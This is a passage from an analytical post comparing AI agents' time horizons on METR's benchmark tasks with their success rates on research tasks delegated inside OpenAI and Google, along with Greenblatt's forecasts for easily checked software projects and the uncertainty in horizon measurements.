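Success also varied widely with the kind of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models. Monitoring tasks may be shorter on average, which would explain part of the difference. Even so, a company deciding which work to give agents would learn more from these two rates than from a single horizon for all research.

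OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It uses the term for AI that can do clearly specified research work under human direction, including some jobs that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Extending the October curve to a task of three working days gives an unaided success rate of about 17 percent. That rate is compatible with the announcement because the intern works under direction. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before the September report had needed at least one intervention. If that was still true in October, agents succeeded on more than 70 percent of such tasks with or without help, twice the unaided rate.

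OpenAI's definition doesn't include a success rate, so the milestone is hard to compare with a horizon. An intern that finishes one in six three-day tasks on its own, and many more with help, is useful but can't replace a researcher. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028. If the 50 percent horizon on delegated tasks kept doubling every five months, it would reach only about 23 hours by then. With METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, it would reach about 58 hours. OpenAI must expect faster progress or think that a horizon of days is enough for a supervised researcher.

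Agents with horizons this short are already valuable. EconoTimes reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, at the prices outside customers pay. Answering a hypothetical survey question, the median researcher said they would give up 30 percent of the team's computing power or 40 percent of its staff to keep the best coding agents. People at the company still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue. According to the September report, high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote.

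### Naam's comparison

Naam compared figures like these with the horizons that forecasters infer from METR's tests. The forecasters take a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and convert it into the horizon METR would be expected to measure. For the best model available on September 1, 2026, this gave 26.7 hours at 80 percent success. Naam found that to be 133 times the horizon inside OpenAI and 177 times the horizon inside Google, which implies

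$$\frac{26.7 \times 60}{133} \approx 12 \text{ minutes} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{26.7 \times 60}{177} \approx 9 \text{ minutes}$$

The Google figure uses data from the model card Google published to describe Gemini 4 Argon. Faisal also gives an adjusted figure of 16 minutes for OpenAI. The fit above gives 16 minutes if the tasks lie in the middle of their bands and 12 if they all lie at the bottom, so both are plausible readings of OpenAI's data.

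Naam also made a fairer comparison by matching each company's data with the model in use instead of the best model anywhere. The ratios then fall to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. The AI 2027 scenario comes out 111 and 114 times too high. According to Faisal, Naam thinks the gap has roughly tripled since June.

Critics have objected that the index isn't the right basis for the comparison, and they have a point about the larger ratios. METR's own tests in November gave a horizon of up to 27 hours at 50 percent success. If the usual fivefold gap between the 50 and 80 percent horizons holds, the 80 percent horizon was about 5.4 hours, a fifth of the projection. Dividing that by Naam's 12 and 9 minutes gives ratios of 27 and 36, fairly close to the 33 and 41 of the model-matched comparison. So the gap at 80 percent is closer to thirtyfold than a hundredfold. It would be much smaller if METR's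 80 percent horizons are ten times too long, as one reanalysis of its data estimates.

A 33-fold gap is five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace, and nothing public suggests that Anthropic is that far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Data from those two companies could still miss the real frontier, because Anthropic hasn't released comparable figures, as Naam points out, and METR had to leave most of its best evidence out of its assessment of the company. But a lead at Anthropic wouldn't explain OpenAI's own results. GPT-6 Astra is among the models that can complete week-long tasks on METR's tests, according to Faisal, while OpenAI's agents had a horizon of about two hours on the tasks its researchers gave them. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to take over research at a leading company in 2027, partly because of METR's assessment, and Anthropic's task data would be a good check on that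 forecast.

A stronger objection is OpenAI's caution that its researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise in success rates doesn't isolate the change in ability. Its September report found that they were delegating more high-level and longer tasks. As agents improve, researchers probably also give them vaguer and more awkward jobs, even among those that would take a person two to four hours. The success rate would then understate progress, and the gap with METR's fixed tests would appear to widen even if nothing had gone wrong with the tests. The success rate could also overstate progress, if researchers learned which jobs agents do well and stopped giving them the rest. Giving new models a sample of old requests would show which effect is larger.

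Some delegated tasks may be impossible. A researcher might ask for a speed-up that can't be achieved, or leave out information that the agent needs. If a share *q* of tasks is impossible at every length, the observed success rate is

$$p_{\text{observed}} = (1-q)\,p_{\text{feasible}}$$

If 15 percent of the tasks are impossible (*q* = 15 percent), OpenAI's October success rates of 46 and 35 percent become 54 and 41 percent on the feasible tasks. The 50 percent horizon rises from 2.2 to 3.5 hours, and the 80 percent horizon from 16 to 33 minutes. With *q* at 25 percent, the 80 percent horizon is still just under an hour, compared with 5.4 hours on METR's tests. Impossible tasks could therefore explain a good part of the gap but not all of it, unless OpenAI's researchers request them much more often than that.

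METR and OpenAI may also be measuring human time differently. METR's times come from people who are new to the code, while OpenAI may be estimating times for a researcher who knows it. In METR's small comparison, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long. If OpenAI does assume a researcher who knows the code and that ratio applies, the 16 minutes would correspond to between 80 minutes and almost five hours in METR's units, leaving a gap of between 1.1-fold and fourfold. The published definition refers only to the time a human would take and does not specify how well that person knows the code, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of this correction applies.

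Such a correction would explain the gap, but forecasters would still have to account for it. A company that wants to replace its researchers has to compare AI with people who know its code. If every task is ten times longer in METR's units than it is for those people, a forecaster has to set the test threshold ten times higher to mark the same event.

Naam's choice of 80 percent also makes the comparison fragile, because 9 to 16 minutes falls within the range where Fithian found that task length hardly affects difficulty. At 50 percent the comparison needs less extrapolation, and the gap is smaller. METR's 27 hours is about 12 times the 2.2 hours implied by OpenAI's data. For March, the best comparison is METR's measurement of roughly 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which is 14 times the 51 minutes in OpenAI's data. That model belongs to another company and its confidence interval was very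 wide, so the small fall from 14 to 12 means little. But the absence of a widening gap at 50 percent suggests that the one Naam found may be confined to high success levels. AI has been getting better at long real tasks at roughly the pace of METR's trend, but it has not become reliable at short ones.

Earlier in the year, Ryan Greenblatt estimated in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that horizons on randomly selected tasks inside AI companies were only two or three times shorter than on METR's suite, and that this gap wasn't growing rapidly. OpenAI's data suggest that his estimate was too optimistic by a factor of four or more at 50 percent success, unless impossible tasks and differences in whose time is counted account for the rest of the gap.

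With a twelvefold gap, AI with a horizon of one work-month on METR's tests would have a horizon of about 14 hours on delegated research tasks. To succeed at half of the month-long tasks a researcher might delegate, it would need a test horizon of about a work-year, which is also Kokotajlo's latest requirement for an automated coder. At 80 percent reliability, the same rough method gives a roughly twentyfold gap, the factor by which Lifland marked up real-work horizons in April 2025. These matches suggest that a large markup was reasonable, but they don't confirm either forecast, because the gap may shrink or grow as tasks get longer.

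### Greenblatt's forecast for easily checked projects

Some real work is much easier for AI than METR's tests. Greenblatt predicted that, by the end of 2026, AI would have a 50 percent horizon of years to decades on fairly difficult software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. He expected the 90 percent horizon on these tasks to be hours or days.

He based this partly on his own experiments, in which he gave agents two software projects that would take people between 3 and 30 work-years each, with one to two hours of written guidance. The agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. One of the programs beat or nearly beat a large commercial product in some respects, but it lacked features, had bugs, and was poorly coded. The agents often chose poor priorities or stopped too early, but they still made progress because they could keep testing the program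 and fixing what failed.

Those projects are very large, but METR might not count them as long tasks. METR defines a task as work that can't be trivially split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour math problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A software project with a good set of tests falls in between, because its parts interact but an agent can often fix them one at a time. A horizon of decades on such projects would be impressive, but it would not show that AI could spend ten years on a single difficult problem.

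METR's result of 27 hours is far below Greenblatt's forecast but doesn't refute it. In March, he estimated that horizons on easily checked tasks were around 20 times as long as on METR's suite, and thought a ratio well over 100 was plausible. Multiplying 27 hours by 20 gives about three work-months, and multiplying it by 100 gives 1.4 work-years. The forecast would come true only if the ratio had grown since March or was already near the top of his range.

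The table compares horizons on the three kinds of task. The rows come from different methods, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

| Tasks | Horizon at 50 percent | Horizon at a higher level |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks delegated by OpenAI's researchers, October 2026 | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes at 80 percent |
| METR's checkable tasks, November 2026 | Up to 27 hours | About 5.4 hours at 80 percent, if the usual ratio holds |
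| Easily checked software tasks, Greenblatt's forecast for the end of 2026 | Years to decades | Hours or days at 90 percent |

In Greenblatt's forecast, the 50 percent horizon is five work-years and the 90 percent horizon is three working days, which differ by a factor of about 400. On METR's curve, the factor between those two success levels is about 13. A forecaster therefore can't take a horizon from one kind of task and use METR's ratios to estimate how reliable AI will be on another.

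Even so, Greenblatt thought AI research was unlikely to be fully automated by the end of 2028. Little of the research now done at AI companies is both easy to check and free of new ideas. An experiment may need a lot of computing power, and someone has to choose it and interpret the result. Building internal tools and writing faster versions of experiments that a researcher has already specified come closest to meeting both conditions. He expected AI that excelled only at such work to speed up research moderately until the company ran into some other limit.

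Greenblatt's own attempts to automate research support this. On an AI research problem that people had already optimized well, his agents made progress that would take a strong professional between a few days and a bit over a week. They mostly made small adjustments, and were poor at finding ideas and deciding which to pursue. On simpler safety research projects, they completed pieces that would take a person between a day and a few weeks, often by doing a lot of low-value extra work to make up for bad choices. Greenblatt thought that AI's judgment was improving substantially more slowly than its general ability as an agent. Agents showed the same weakness on METR's judgment tasks eight months later.

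He suggested that the AI's ability to check its own work matters most. Some tasks are easy for a company to score in training but hard for the AI to check while it works. He thought these were much closer in difficulty to tasks that nobody can check easily than to tasks the AI can check itself. That would explain why his agents did so well on huge software projects when the same models struggled with much shorter tasks in METR's suite, which METR can score automatically but an agent often can't check as it works. It also means that automatic scoring doesn't make a test task representative of the easiest real work.

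### How uncertain the horizon levels are

METR's measured horizons are uncertain even for the test tasks themselves. When METR enlarged its task suite in January, it attributed the changes in individual models' horizons mainly to the new selection of tasks and to random noise (METR, 2026). Fithian recommends reading horizons together with plots that check whether tasks that take humans longer are still harder for AI, particularly once a suite includes longer tasks.

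In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, published on November 29, accounting for the uncertainty in human times widened the confidence intervals for horizons by 14 percent. The correction for failed human attempts would raise the 27-hour horizon to between 35 and 40 hours if it also applied to the new suite, where most human times are estimates.

Doubling times barely moved, but a bias that ErnestScribbler couldn't test might affect them more. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, those tasks would appear shorter than they are for a typical professional. Recent models' horizons would then be underestimated relative to older models', and the true pace would be faster than measured. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data that would settle this.

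The larger problem is that a systematic error in human completion times could put every horizon off by a factor of 2.3. A forecaster interested only in the pace of progress can ignore this, but someone who wants to know whether AI has passed a particular threshold can't. The best models' measured horizon of 27 hours could really be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours, and at the current pace, going from 12 to 62 takes almost nine months. If an AI company promised to stop and reassess when METR's tests showed a horizon of one work-month, the true horizon could by then be anywhere from 73 to 384 hours.
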